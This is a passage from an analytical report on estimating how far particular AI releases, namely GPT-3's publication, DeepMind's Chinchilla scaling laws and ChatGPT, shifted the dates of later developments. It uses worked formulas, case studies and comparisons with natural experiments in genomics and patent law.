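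For the first estimate, he plotted the training compute of language models and other AI systems published before GPT-3 against time, and extended the trend until it reached GPT-3's level. Five versions of the trend gave dates between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3's actual date, with a weighted average of about 25 months. That average was probably too late, because the trend predicts when a typical system would reach that level and GPT-3 was an ambitious one. The second estimate allowed for this by using the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, since language models with ten times the trend's compute were fairly common. That date was late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. The third estimate came from an offhand comment by a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early.

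He gave the three estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

The answer depends heavily on the weights. Swapping the first two gives more than 15 months.

His 90% interval was 5 to 17 months, and it's too narrow. He allowed 10 months either side of each estimate, a figure he got from the standard deviation of four of the five trend forecasts. For a bell-shaped distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations each way, or about 16 months. He then combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, which shrinks the margin to about six months:

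$$\sqrt{(0.3 \times 10)^2 + (0.5 \times 10)^2 + (0.2 \times 10)^2} \approx 6$$

But the first two estimates use the same data. If all three errors moved together, the margin would stay at 10 months. Cottier acknowledges the overlap and says his interval should probably be wider. If both corrections were applied in full, the interval would include zero, so GPT-3 might have arrived about when people should have expected it.

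The estimate of how surprising GPT-3 was, 11 months, is a starting point for estimating how much it sped up other developers. Cottier adjusted it by intuition. Turc, the former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 had impressed people as engineering more than it had surprised them, and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He therefore cut the estimate to six months. He also widened the interval to 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning. Rethink Priorities also gives six months as the time before anyone else would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. Because the cut from 11 months to six was a judgment call, a critic with a better source inside Google could reasonably choose a different figure.

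### Multiple discovery

*Multiple discovery*, when two groups reach the same result independently, sometimes provides direct evidence about rediscovery. It usually happens because both groups are building on the same earlier work. If the second group was three months behind, the first group's publication brought the result forward by about three months at most.

Cottier looked for this in the case of GPT-3 and found little. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. The scaling laws were published four months before the GPT-3 paper, which was just about enough time for a well-prepared rival to act on them, but nobody announced a comparable model for a year. A rival might have had a near-identical result and held it back to add something new. Cottier considers this less than 50% likely, because he thinks the extra work would probably have taken less than six months,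 and no such paper appeared in that time.

A senior OpenAI member told Shevlane that the delay before the GPT-3 paper was tense because a competitor might have published first. As far as Cottier could tell, no competitor was that close, though he wasn't confident that OpenAI had published too early. A developer's fear of being beaten to publication is therefore weak evidence that the rediscovery delay was short.

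An analyst who uses a pair of near-simultaneous papers must check that the second group had its main result before it heard about the first group's work. Dated drafts, conference submissions and code histories can show this. RoseTTAFold appeared on the same day as the full AlphaFold 2 method, but it fails this test because its team had worked from an outline of DeepMind's system. The analyst should also measure the gap between the dates when the two groups had working results, which may differ a good deal from the gap between their papers.

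Pairs of papers also give a biased sample. A discovery that nobody else was close to making has no twin, so averaging the gaps between twins leaves out the longest delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher lists ten findings. Four had independent matches after 1, 2, 4 and 5 months, and the other six had none within a year. The average gap among the four is three months. If rediscovery is equally likely in every month, a better estimate divides all the months of waiting by the number of rediscoveries:

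$$\frac{1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 \times 12}{4} = 21 \text{ months}$$

This estimate may still be wrong, because publication leads other groups to abandon their own attempts, and nobody can see when they would have succeeded. But it's much closer to the truth than three months. The list of findings has to be made before the search for twins begins.

### A worked example: the value of published hyperparameters

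Cottier's estimate of what GPT-3's published hyperparameters were worth is small enough to follow in full. He first asked what share of a project's total computing cost goes on finding good settings. His own intuition was 35%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. A researcher who had trained large models at an industry laboratory suggested about 10% and was sure that it lay between 1% and 30%. Cottier gave the researcher three times as much weight as himself:

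$$0.25 \times 35\% + 0.75 \times 10\% \approx 16\%$$

He averaged the ends of the two intervals in the same way, which gave roughly 3% to 40%.

That is the cost of finding the settings from scratch. Without OpenAI's paper, a group copying GPT-3 could still have started from settings published for similar models. Those settings would have fitted less well, and a learning rate that is too high can make training unstable, so the group would have needed some tests of its own. Cottier halved his figures to allow for this, which gives a saving of 8% of the compute cost, with an interval of 1% to 20%.

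Halving is a guess about the counterfactual, and both it and the weighting affect the result as much as anything else in the calculation. Using the expert's figure alone would have given 5%, and equal weights would have given about 11%.

A copy of GPT-3 cost about $6 million in compute, counting trial runs, with an interval of $4 million to $10 million. Eight per cent of that is $480,000, but Cottier reports a saving of $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million. The figures differ because he used a simulation, which repeatedly draws a share and a cost at random from their ranges and multiplies them. The result therefore depends on the shape of the ranges as well as on the best guesses. If both quantities follow a lognormal distribution, which never falls below zero and has a long upper tail, then a share with an interval of 1% to 20% averages 6.8%, and the cost averages $6.6 million.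 Their product is about $445,000, close to his figure, though the upper end comes out nearer $1.4 million than $1.6 million. Under the same assumption, the middle value of the saving would be $280,000, which is lower than the average because a few very large outcomes pull the average up. An analyst who reports a simulated figure should say whether it is the average or the middle value.

The value of the same piece of information can also be estimated as time saved. Rethink Priorities puts the saving for GPT-NeoX-20B at one month, with an interval of zero to three months, but a more detailed part of the same study puts it at two weeks, with an interval of zero to six weeks. The intervals overlap, so the difference hardly changes the conclusion, but it does show that the evidence only loosely constrains the central estimate.

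### Converting a saving into a date shift

A saving in compute becomes a saving in time if the recipient is waiting for computing power and its supply is growing steadily. Let $G$ be the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same performance, and let $r$ be the growth in available compute, in powers of ten per year. Then

$$\text{date shift} = \frac{\log_{10} G}{r}$$

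An 8% saving corresponds to $G = 1/0.92 \approx 1.09$. In one of the trends Cottier used, training compute for language models grew by about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year before GPT-3. At that rate, the formula gives about 0.045 years, or a little over two weeks, which is close to the lower of his two time estimates. The agreement is partly luck, because EleutherAI depended on donated chips and its supply of compute did not grow steadily.

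When the information decides whether a project starts at all, the calculation compares two dates. Let $d$ be the rediscovery delay, $b$ the time the recipient needs to build the system once it has the information, and $w$ the time it would have needed working alone, all in months from the release. Then

$$\text{date shift} = \min(d + b,\ w) - b$$

In an invented case, a recipient needs five months to build a system from a published finding and would have needed eight months through its own research, so the release shifts its completion by three months. Another developer would have published the same finding six months after the release. If the recipient's own research would have taken 20 months, it would have used that later publication and finished after 11 months, so the shift would be six months. In this model, the shift for any one recipient can't exceed the rediscovery delay, which is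 the time between the release and when someone else would have published the finding.

A release that shifts one recipient's timeline also doesn't necessarily shift the whole field's. Even if published code had brought OPT-175B forward by two weeks, the most capable models would have arrived when they did, because Google and DeepMind were already ahead of it.

### Common errors and how to notice them

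People remember the releases that changed something, so a researcher who picks cases from memory will find large effects. The average of those effects will be a poor estimate for an ordinary paper. To avoid this, the researcher can draw cases from a list that someone compiled for another purpose, such as every model above a size threshold or every paper in one conference session. If none of the chosen cases had an effect near zero, the selection is probably biased.

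GPT-3 may also be unusual in how long others took to match it. A reader of Cottier's study asked why two small companies had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 so much faster than anyone matched GPT-3. Cottier replied that one of their models, Stable Diffusion, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, on chips up to six times as efficient, so it might have been 36 times cheaper to train. However, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, had no open equal for about two years, much like GPT-3. Cottier guessed that if his cases did not generalise at all, his probabilities for his broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average.

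An analyst can also mistake a decision not to copy a model for an inability to copy it. All nine of the GPT-3-like models that Cottier identified between GPT-3 and OPT-175B differed from GPT-3 in size, language or training method. Their developers could probably have made a plain copy, but a new result attracts more attention. EleutherAI is harder to interpret. Cottier attributes its failure to match GPT-3 to a shortage of chips. Sid Black, a lead contributor, estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the compute, but Cottier thought this was too confident. An analyst should still ask whether such a group held back on purpose. If it had, more chips would not have produced a full-size copy, and the episode would be weaker evidence about how much compute limits diffusion.

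Public records rarely settle such questions, because a group that holds back its work may leave no trace. According to Shevlane, AI21 Labs trained a model like GPT-2 and then followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues, although it did not agree that the risks justified the delay. An outsider counting published models would have missed AI21's model. Funding applications, abandoned training runs and interviews with former staff are better places to look.

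A common way to overestimate a release's effect is to credit it with what several causes produced. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, about seven times as much as OPT-175B's. Hardware might account for most of that difference, because Meta trained OPT-175B on newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. That would leave much less to credit to two years of published papers and code. To catch this error, the analyst can list every other cause over the same period, estimate each one separately and multiply the factors together. If the product is larger than the change that actually happened, at least one estimate is too high.

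Time savings can be double-counted in the same way. Suppose a project needed both a published dataset and a published training program, and would have waited six months if either had been missing. An analyst who applies the counterfactual test to each release separately would credit each with saving six months, but together they saved only six. When releases depend on one another, the analyst should estimate their combined effect before dividing the credit.

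Hindsight makes past discoveries look obvious. After scaling worked, people who had doubted it could easily remember having expected it, which would shorten their estimates of the rediscovery delay. Turc recalled that GPT-3 wasn't surprising, but the safety-laboratory researcher said that before GPT-3 it had not been clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient. Both spoke about two years after GPT-3 appeared. Forecasts, budgets and peer reviews written beforehand are much better evidence, and the analyst should trust them over memories if people consistently remember being less surprised than their own documents suggest. Cottier's trend lines are also useful because he cut off the data just before GPT-3's release.

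The final search for contrary evidence works best when the analyst writes down in advance what would change the estimate. For example, a Google plan from early 2020 for a model similar in size to GPT-3 would have sharply reduced the six-month estimate. Outside readers also help. About 14 people working in AI governance read Cottier's summaries, and each questioned at least one point. His manager reviewed the whole study for reasonableness, but was not an expert and did not vet the reasoning thoroughly. Cottier says many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also says he stopped when other projects seemed more worthwhile, although he could still see ways to improve the study.

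### Natural experiments in other fields

A case study of one release has no comparison group. Economists have found comparison groups in biology, where outside events restricted access to some research materials but left similar ones open. Researchers can use these *natural experiments* to check whether the effect sizes estimated in case studies are plausible.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put every gene sequence online within 24 hours. The private company Celera published a draft of the genome in 2001 but used contracts to restrict the genes the public project had not yet reached. Anyone could look at Celera's data, but the company charged substantial fees for it, and firms had to negotiate a licence before selling anything they developed from it. By 2003 the public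 project had sequenced all the genes in Celera's draft, and the restrictions lapsed. Of the 27,882 genes known at the time of the study, 1,682 had spent up to two years under Celera's terms.

By 2009 those genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals had used about 3% of them in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams ran two further tests. One followed individual genes over time to see whether research increased when the restriction ended. The other compared Celera's genes with each other to see whether those it held longer attracted less research. This second comparison is fair because, among Celera's genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project would reach it. Overall, she estimates that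 the restriction reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.

In a second case, DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice and restricted how academics could use them. In 1998 and 1999, according to the American Economic Association, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with the company that removed this barrier. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked engineered mice to the scientific papers that described them and compared later research on mice covered by the agreements with research on other engineered mice.

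Their method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. In an invented example, citations to papers on the freed mice rise from 10 to 14 a year, while those to papers on other mice rise from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is three citations a year, or 27% more than the 11 expected without the agreements. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the agreements had not been made.

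Murray and colleagues found a significant increase in follow-on research. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations rose by 20% to 40%. New researchers entered the field and explored more varied directions, and the creation of new engineered mice did not fall. That last result is relevant, at least for academics, to the worry that openness removes the reward for inventing things.

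Patent law offers comparisons closer to a decision about publication, because legal changes sometimes affect how soon people can read about an invention without affecting who owns it. During the Second World War, the US government ordered some inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and it lifted most of the orders in 1945. More recently, the US Patent Office began publishing most applications filed since late 2000 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them confidential until it granted a patent. The 18-month rule gives the cleaner comparison because it depends on the filing date, and inventions filed just before and just after the change should be similar. Officials applied the wartime orders to inventions they considered militarily important, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of that selection.

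### What carries over to AI

The genome and mouse studies both found that modest restrictions, short of complete secrecy, can change the amount of later research by roughly a quarter. This is evidence against the argument that access terms never matter because determined people will get around them. As the varied new work on the mice shows, a case study that traces only the obvious next uses of a release will miss people who enter the field because of it.

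The size of the effect carries over to AI less well. Celera and DuPont restricted access through licences and fees, which is closer to structured access than to withholding a method entirely. A genetic test can take only weeks or months to develop once someone has linked a gene to a disease, but training a leading language model takes a great deal of compute. Free information may therefore lead to less extra work by groups that can't afford to use it, and more by the few that can.

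A drop in the number of papers doesn't directly show how long research was delayed. Suppose research on a gene would have proceeded at a steady pace from 2001 to 2009. A complete stop for two years, followed by a return to the normal pace, would reduce the total number of papers by 25%. So would a 25% slowdown throughout the period. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because after a temporary stop the field stays two years behind, while under a permanent slowdown it falls further behind each year.

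Williams also notes that she measured the effect of Celera's restrictions once the company was already in the race, not whether the race itself was worthwhile. After Celera launched in 1998, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the company with the change. Celera's restrictions may therefore have slowed research on the genes it controlled, while its competition led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner.

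## Case study: the Chinchilla scaling laws

In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers of large language models had been training networks that were too big on too little text. The finding's direct benefit is unusually easy to calculate, but it differs greatly from the date shift.

Before the Chinchilla paper, the best public guide to dividing compute between model size and training data was the set of scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI published in January 2020. Under those laws, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the network 5.5 times as big and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), the Chinchilla paper, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

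### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of a budget in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run was best at each level of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the network within each, which produced a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

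$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the third shrinks as $D$ grows.

Since compute is roughly $6ND$, a developer with a fixed budget can only enlarge the network by using less text. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction no longer helps, which happens when

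$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with the budget gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the optimal network size and number of training tokens both grow with the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for network size, whereas Kaplan's was 0.73.

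Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights and normally falls during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model. A model halfway through a long schedule performs worse than one that has completed a shorter schedule, so their figures understated what training on less text could achieve. This biased their fit towards larger models. Most of the models Kaplan's team trained were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

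### The test against Gopher

DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. It had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of text. The three methods predicted that the best model for the same compute would have 40 to 70 billion weights. DeepMind used that amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight.

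On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the way it split text into tokens and the mix of training text, and some of these changes helped. Four times as much training text also raises the chance that a model has already seen test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the word-prediction tests. They also had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, a model a quarter of the size scored better on nearly every test, which is strong evidence for the direction of the correction, though weaker evidence for its exact magnitude.

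### Later checks of the fit

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind had reported 80% confidence intervals only 0.001 wide for the exponents, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the constants were wrong because the team had averaged errors across runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. DeepMind also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the error worse.

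| Constant | DeepMind, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The mistake affected only the third method. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula recommended about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The corrected formula recommends about 20. It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Gopher's limited network size adds about 0.05 to its predicted loss above the irreducible $E$, while its limited text adds about 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08.

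*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepMind's paper was ambiguous about how many weights its models had. Schaeffer and colleagues compared three ways of counting them, which differed by up to 15.2% for a single model, but the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per weight under all three. When they deliberately altered the counts, multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets, while adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew. The second kind of error is realistic because studies disagree about whether to count the weights that represent individual tokens. That disagreement partly explains the gap between Kaplan's results and DeepMind's.

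These checks reuse DeepMind's experiments, so they can't reveal a problem with the experiments themselves. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a different formula to the same data and got a ratio of about 36, though it agreed that the network and the text should grow almost equally. Better support comes from independent work. A Google team replicated equal growth in 2023, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek found roughly the same in 2024, but with a lower best ratio for higher-quality text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that fitting choices can change such conclusions significantly.

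The exact ratio matters little. With the corrected constants and GPT-3's compute, a developer that used half or twice the ideal ratio would waste only about 4% of its budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for Llama 3, a large open-weight model from Meta. The valley method overestimated the ideal amount of text by about 60%, which would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or around $1.4 million. So even if DeepMind had withheld the constants, a competent rival would have gained nearly all of the benefit from the general advice to use a smaller network and far more text.

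### How large the efficiency gain was

Nobody trained a smaller model to match Gopher exactly, so the published estimates of the compute-equivalent gain are calculations from fitted formulas.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) uses one loss formula for Kaplan's scaling laws and another for DeepMind's. For each compute budget, it finds the lowest loss possible under Kaplan's formula, then calculates how much compute it would take to reach that loss under DeepMind's. The gain is the original budget divided by this amount. It was 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights.

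In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) assumed that DeepMind's formula is correct. They used it to calculate the loss of a model with the network size and amount of text that Kaplan's rule recommends for a given compute budget, then calculated how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. They report a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. That budget is far below the frontier, since GPT-3 had used over 20 times as much compute in 2020.

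The two results describe very different amounts of compute, so they agree less than they appear to. At PaLM's budget, the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives about 26, compared with 4 from Ho and colleagues. The discrepancy comes partly from the assumption, shared by both calculations, that developers followed Kaplan's rule. As Gundlach and colleagues read the rule, a developer with GPT-3's compute would have trained a network of about 500 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per weight. OpenAI used 1.7 tokens per weight. Ho and colleagues regard that as close to Kaplan's advice, whereas Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows what recipe many developers followed.

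The assumption is unnecessary for models whose size and training text are public. The loss above $E$ for a well-balanced model falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so the gain over any actual model is

$$G = \left(\frac{L_{\text{actual}} - E}{L_{\text{best}} - E}\right)^{(\alpha+\beta)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss possible with the same compute. For GPT-3 and the corrected constants, the two differences are 0.1914 and 0.1751 and the exponent is 5.61, which gives a gain of about 1.6. The table applies the same arithmetic to three models.

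| Model | Tokens per weight | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| PaLM | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Correcting the fit roughly halves the gain. Part of the drop comes from rounding, since DeepMind's unrounded constants give a gain of 2.4 for GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues also used the rounded constants to get their gain of 3.7, which falls to about 2.4 with the corrected ones. The corrected constants, especially $B$, also have wide margins of error, so 1.6 to 2 is a better but still imprecise estimate of the gain for the largest models of the time.

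The benefit of DeepMind's correction also depends on scale. Kaplan's rule was close to right for the small models it was based on, but its error grew with compute beyond that range. The correction therefore helped developers with the largest budgets most, while a university group training small models gained little.

### Converting the gain into months

Researchers often express an efficiency gain as the time that ordinary algorithmic progress would take to deliver it. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every $h$ months, a gain of $G$ is worth

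$$\text{months} = h \times \log_2 G$$

Ho and colleagues estimated the halving time from over 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14. A gain of 3.7 is 1.89 doublings, because $\log_2 3.7 = 1.89$, and at 8 months each these take about 15 months. For a rate stated as a multiple $r$ per year, the equivalent formula is

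$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

If progress is 3× a year, this gives $12 \times 1.308/1.099 \approx 14$ months. At 6× a year, a fast rate chosen for comparison, it gives $12 \times 1.308/1.792 \approx 9$ months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress from 2012 to 2023 was slower, at 2.1× a year.

| Gain | 2.1 times a year | Doubling every 8 months | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
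|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8 months | 5 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 2.4 | 14 months | 10 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3.7 | 21 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 22 months | 16 months | 15 months | 9 months |

The rate is less certain than the table makes it look. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress came from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute, so the rate depends on which model is used as the baseline. In their example, the same series of models improves by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, an older type of network, and not at all relative to the standard Transformer.

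The months in the table also overstate how far ahead a developer would be in capability, because developers increase their compute too. Gundlach and colleagues cite compute growth by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models. If efficiency also doubles every 8 months (a factor of 2.83 a year), effective compute grows by a factor of 11.6 a year. A 3.7-fold efficiency gain then equals about 6 months of total progress, and a 1.6-fold gain equals just over 2 months.

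### Why this is not the date shift

All of these conversions compare a world with the finding to one in which nobody ever makes it, but publishing affects only how soon other developers learn of it.

Suppose others would have found the result $d$ months after DeepMind published it. Until then, publication puts them ahead of where they would have been. After that, they have the same method in both cases, and the original gap closes. Let $h_{\text{total}}$ be the efficiency gain expressed in months of total progress, and let $t$ be how long after publication developers reach some milestone. If nothing compounds in the meantime, then

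$$\text{date shift} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(h_{\text{total}},\ d - t)\bigr)$$

If the delay is 6 months and the gain is worth 6 months, developers could reach a milestone two months after publication instead of six. Publication would not change when they reach a milestone eight months away, however large the efficiency gain.

In practice the temporary gain does compound somewhat, because developers can run more experiments on the same budget during those six months, and a better model may bring in revenue and investment. These effects can bring distant milestones forward, but only by a fraction of the temporary gain.

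The following illustration uses invented figures. Half of the leading developers lacked the result and would have found it in 6 months, and the other half already had it. The average temporary gain is then at most

$$0.5 \times 6 = 3 \text{ months}$$

If a tenth of that lasts, publication brings distant milestones forward by 0.3 months, or about 9 days. A tenth would be right if, for example, developers who lacked the finding would have done research 10% faster with it during those six months. The true figure could easily be lower, because researchers run most experiments on small models, where the correction saves little compute.

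### Who else knew

DeepMind's comparison table shows that other developers were training on little text relative to the size of their models. Google's LaMDA used about 1.2 tokens per weight, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 used 1.7, and a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and NVIDIA used only 0.5. Ho and colleagues think Google probably trained PaLM before the new laws existed. If so, even Google, which shares a parent company with DeepMind, did not have the finding in time to change a very expensive training run. The estimate that half of developers lacked the result may therefore be too low.

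Nobody published the correction in the 26 months between Kaplan's paper and DeepMind's. If discovery was equally likely in every month, one discovery in 26 months suggests that the next independent one was about 26 months away. One case doesn't justify much confidence in this estimate, and the estimate would be shorter if others had made the discovery privately.

There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay. The error in Kaplan's rule cost more as budgets grew, so developers had more to gain from checking it. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a direct comparison at $10^{21}$ operations per run, about 0.3% of GPT-3's compute, and found that the model size their analysis recommended had a clear advantage over Kaplan's. At Rethink Priorities' estimate of GPT-3's cost, two such runs would have cost under $80,000. A leading developer could easily afford that, so it needed only to suspect that the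 rule was wrong.

OpenAI is the hardest case. It had trained GPT-3 on about three times as much text as Gundlach and colleagues' version of Kaplan's rule implies, so it was not following that version even in 2020. But GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per weight is still far below the Chinchilla rule's 20, and OpenAI may have chosen a smaller network for practical reasons. No dated public document supports the rumours that OpenAI had privately corrected its own rule before March 2022. Ho and colleagues consider it unlikely that OpenAI trained GPT-4 without better scaling laws, but the company could have learned them from DeepMind or worked them out itself. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's training private.

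We know much more about which developers used the Chinchilla paper's methods than about what they knew before it was published. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers that have used DeepMind's valley method. The paper was therefore useful to them, but we have little evidence of how long they would have taken without it, so an analyst could defend a rediscovery delay of anything from a few months to about two years.

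### Cheaper models and the demand for text

The compute-equivalent gain covers only training, so it understates the publication's importance. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights, so Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much as Gopher to generate each word. Hoffmann and colleagues expected the smaller size to make models much easier to use, including on smaller hardware.

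The formula also shows developers how much extra training a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. With GPT-3's compute and the corrected constants, the network with the lowest loss has about 53 billion weights. A developer could halve that number and keep the same loss by using about 26% more training compute, which is worthwhile for a model with millions of users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers now train small models on far more text so that they are cheap to run. Czech and colleagues add that the largest models still often stay close to the compute-optimal ratio. Cheaper use could bring more customers and then more investment, which would make more of the temporary gain last.

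The need for training text limits the benefit for some developers. Hoffmann and colleagues' main estimate is that a model of GPT-3's size needs about 3.7 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training compute, 12 times what OpenAI used. A developer without that much good text can't fully apply the correction to a large model, even if it has the compute.

### Which inputs matter most

For milestones that come after the rediscovery delay, the estimate depends on the share of developers who lacked the result, the length of the delay and the fraction of the temporary gain that lasts. The cases below are hypothetical, and each assumes an efficiency gain large enough to fill the whole delay.

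| Case | Lacked the result | Delay | Fraction that lasts | Lasting date shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A quarter | 3 months | 2% | Half a day |
| Middle | Half | 6 months | 10% | 9 days |
| High | All | 18 months | 30% | 5.4 months |

Between the low and high cases, the fraction that lasts varies by a factor of 15, the delay by a factor of 6, and the share of developers by a factor of 4. The high case is probably too high, because a 3.7-fold efficiency gain is worth only about 6 months of total progress and can't account for an 18-month delay. Applying that limit reduces the lasting shift in the high case to just under two months. If the true efficiency gain was 1.6-fold, the same limit reduces the middle case from 9 days to about 3 or 4.

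Dated training plans from OpenAI or Google could considerably narrow the range for the delay. The fraction that lasts is harder to estimate, because an analyst would have to learn what developers did with the compute they saved and whether that work led to anything they would not soon have found anyway.

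## Case study: ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without a technical paper, code or weights. Other companies mainly learned from it how many people wanted to talk to a language model. Unlike the Chinchilla paper, which helped developers use compute more efficiently, ChatGPT persuaded executives and investors to spend more. An analyst therefore has to estimate how far it shifted the dates of later advances largely from that extra spending.

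### What was new in November 2022

ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI was already selling close relatives of that model through its API. In an online discussion, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, one participant thought GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did if the user was willing to wrangle it, and that ChatGPT mainly offered a more accessible interface. Another replied that the key difference was public attention. But OpenAI had also trained the new model to hold a conversation, and some people noticed the improvement. One person who had repeatedly tried to have an interesting dialogue with an earlier API model found ChatGPT plainly better at it on the day it came out.

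ChatGPT was also free and needed no programming. Using a web analytics firm's traffic data, the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, and about 13 million visitors a day, more than double the December figure. UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

OpenAI had not expected this. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). About 200 people had tested ChatGPT beforehand, and OpenAI had to pay them to use it. GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and staff who had used it saw mostly flaws in the older model behind ChatGPT. Brockman said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to make its systems for serving the public reliable before GPT-4 came out in March 2023.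 The plan was sensible, since almost every system broke under the load and even the login page became a bottleneck.

This account comes from an interested party nearly four years later, and Brockman's answer did not mention competitors. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, read New York Times reporting as implying that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4. Both accounts could be true, and they matter to the estimate because both imply that OpenAI would have offered the public something similar within months anyway.

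### How other companies responded

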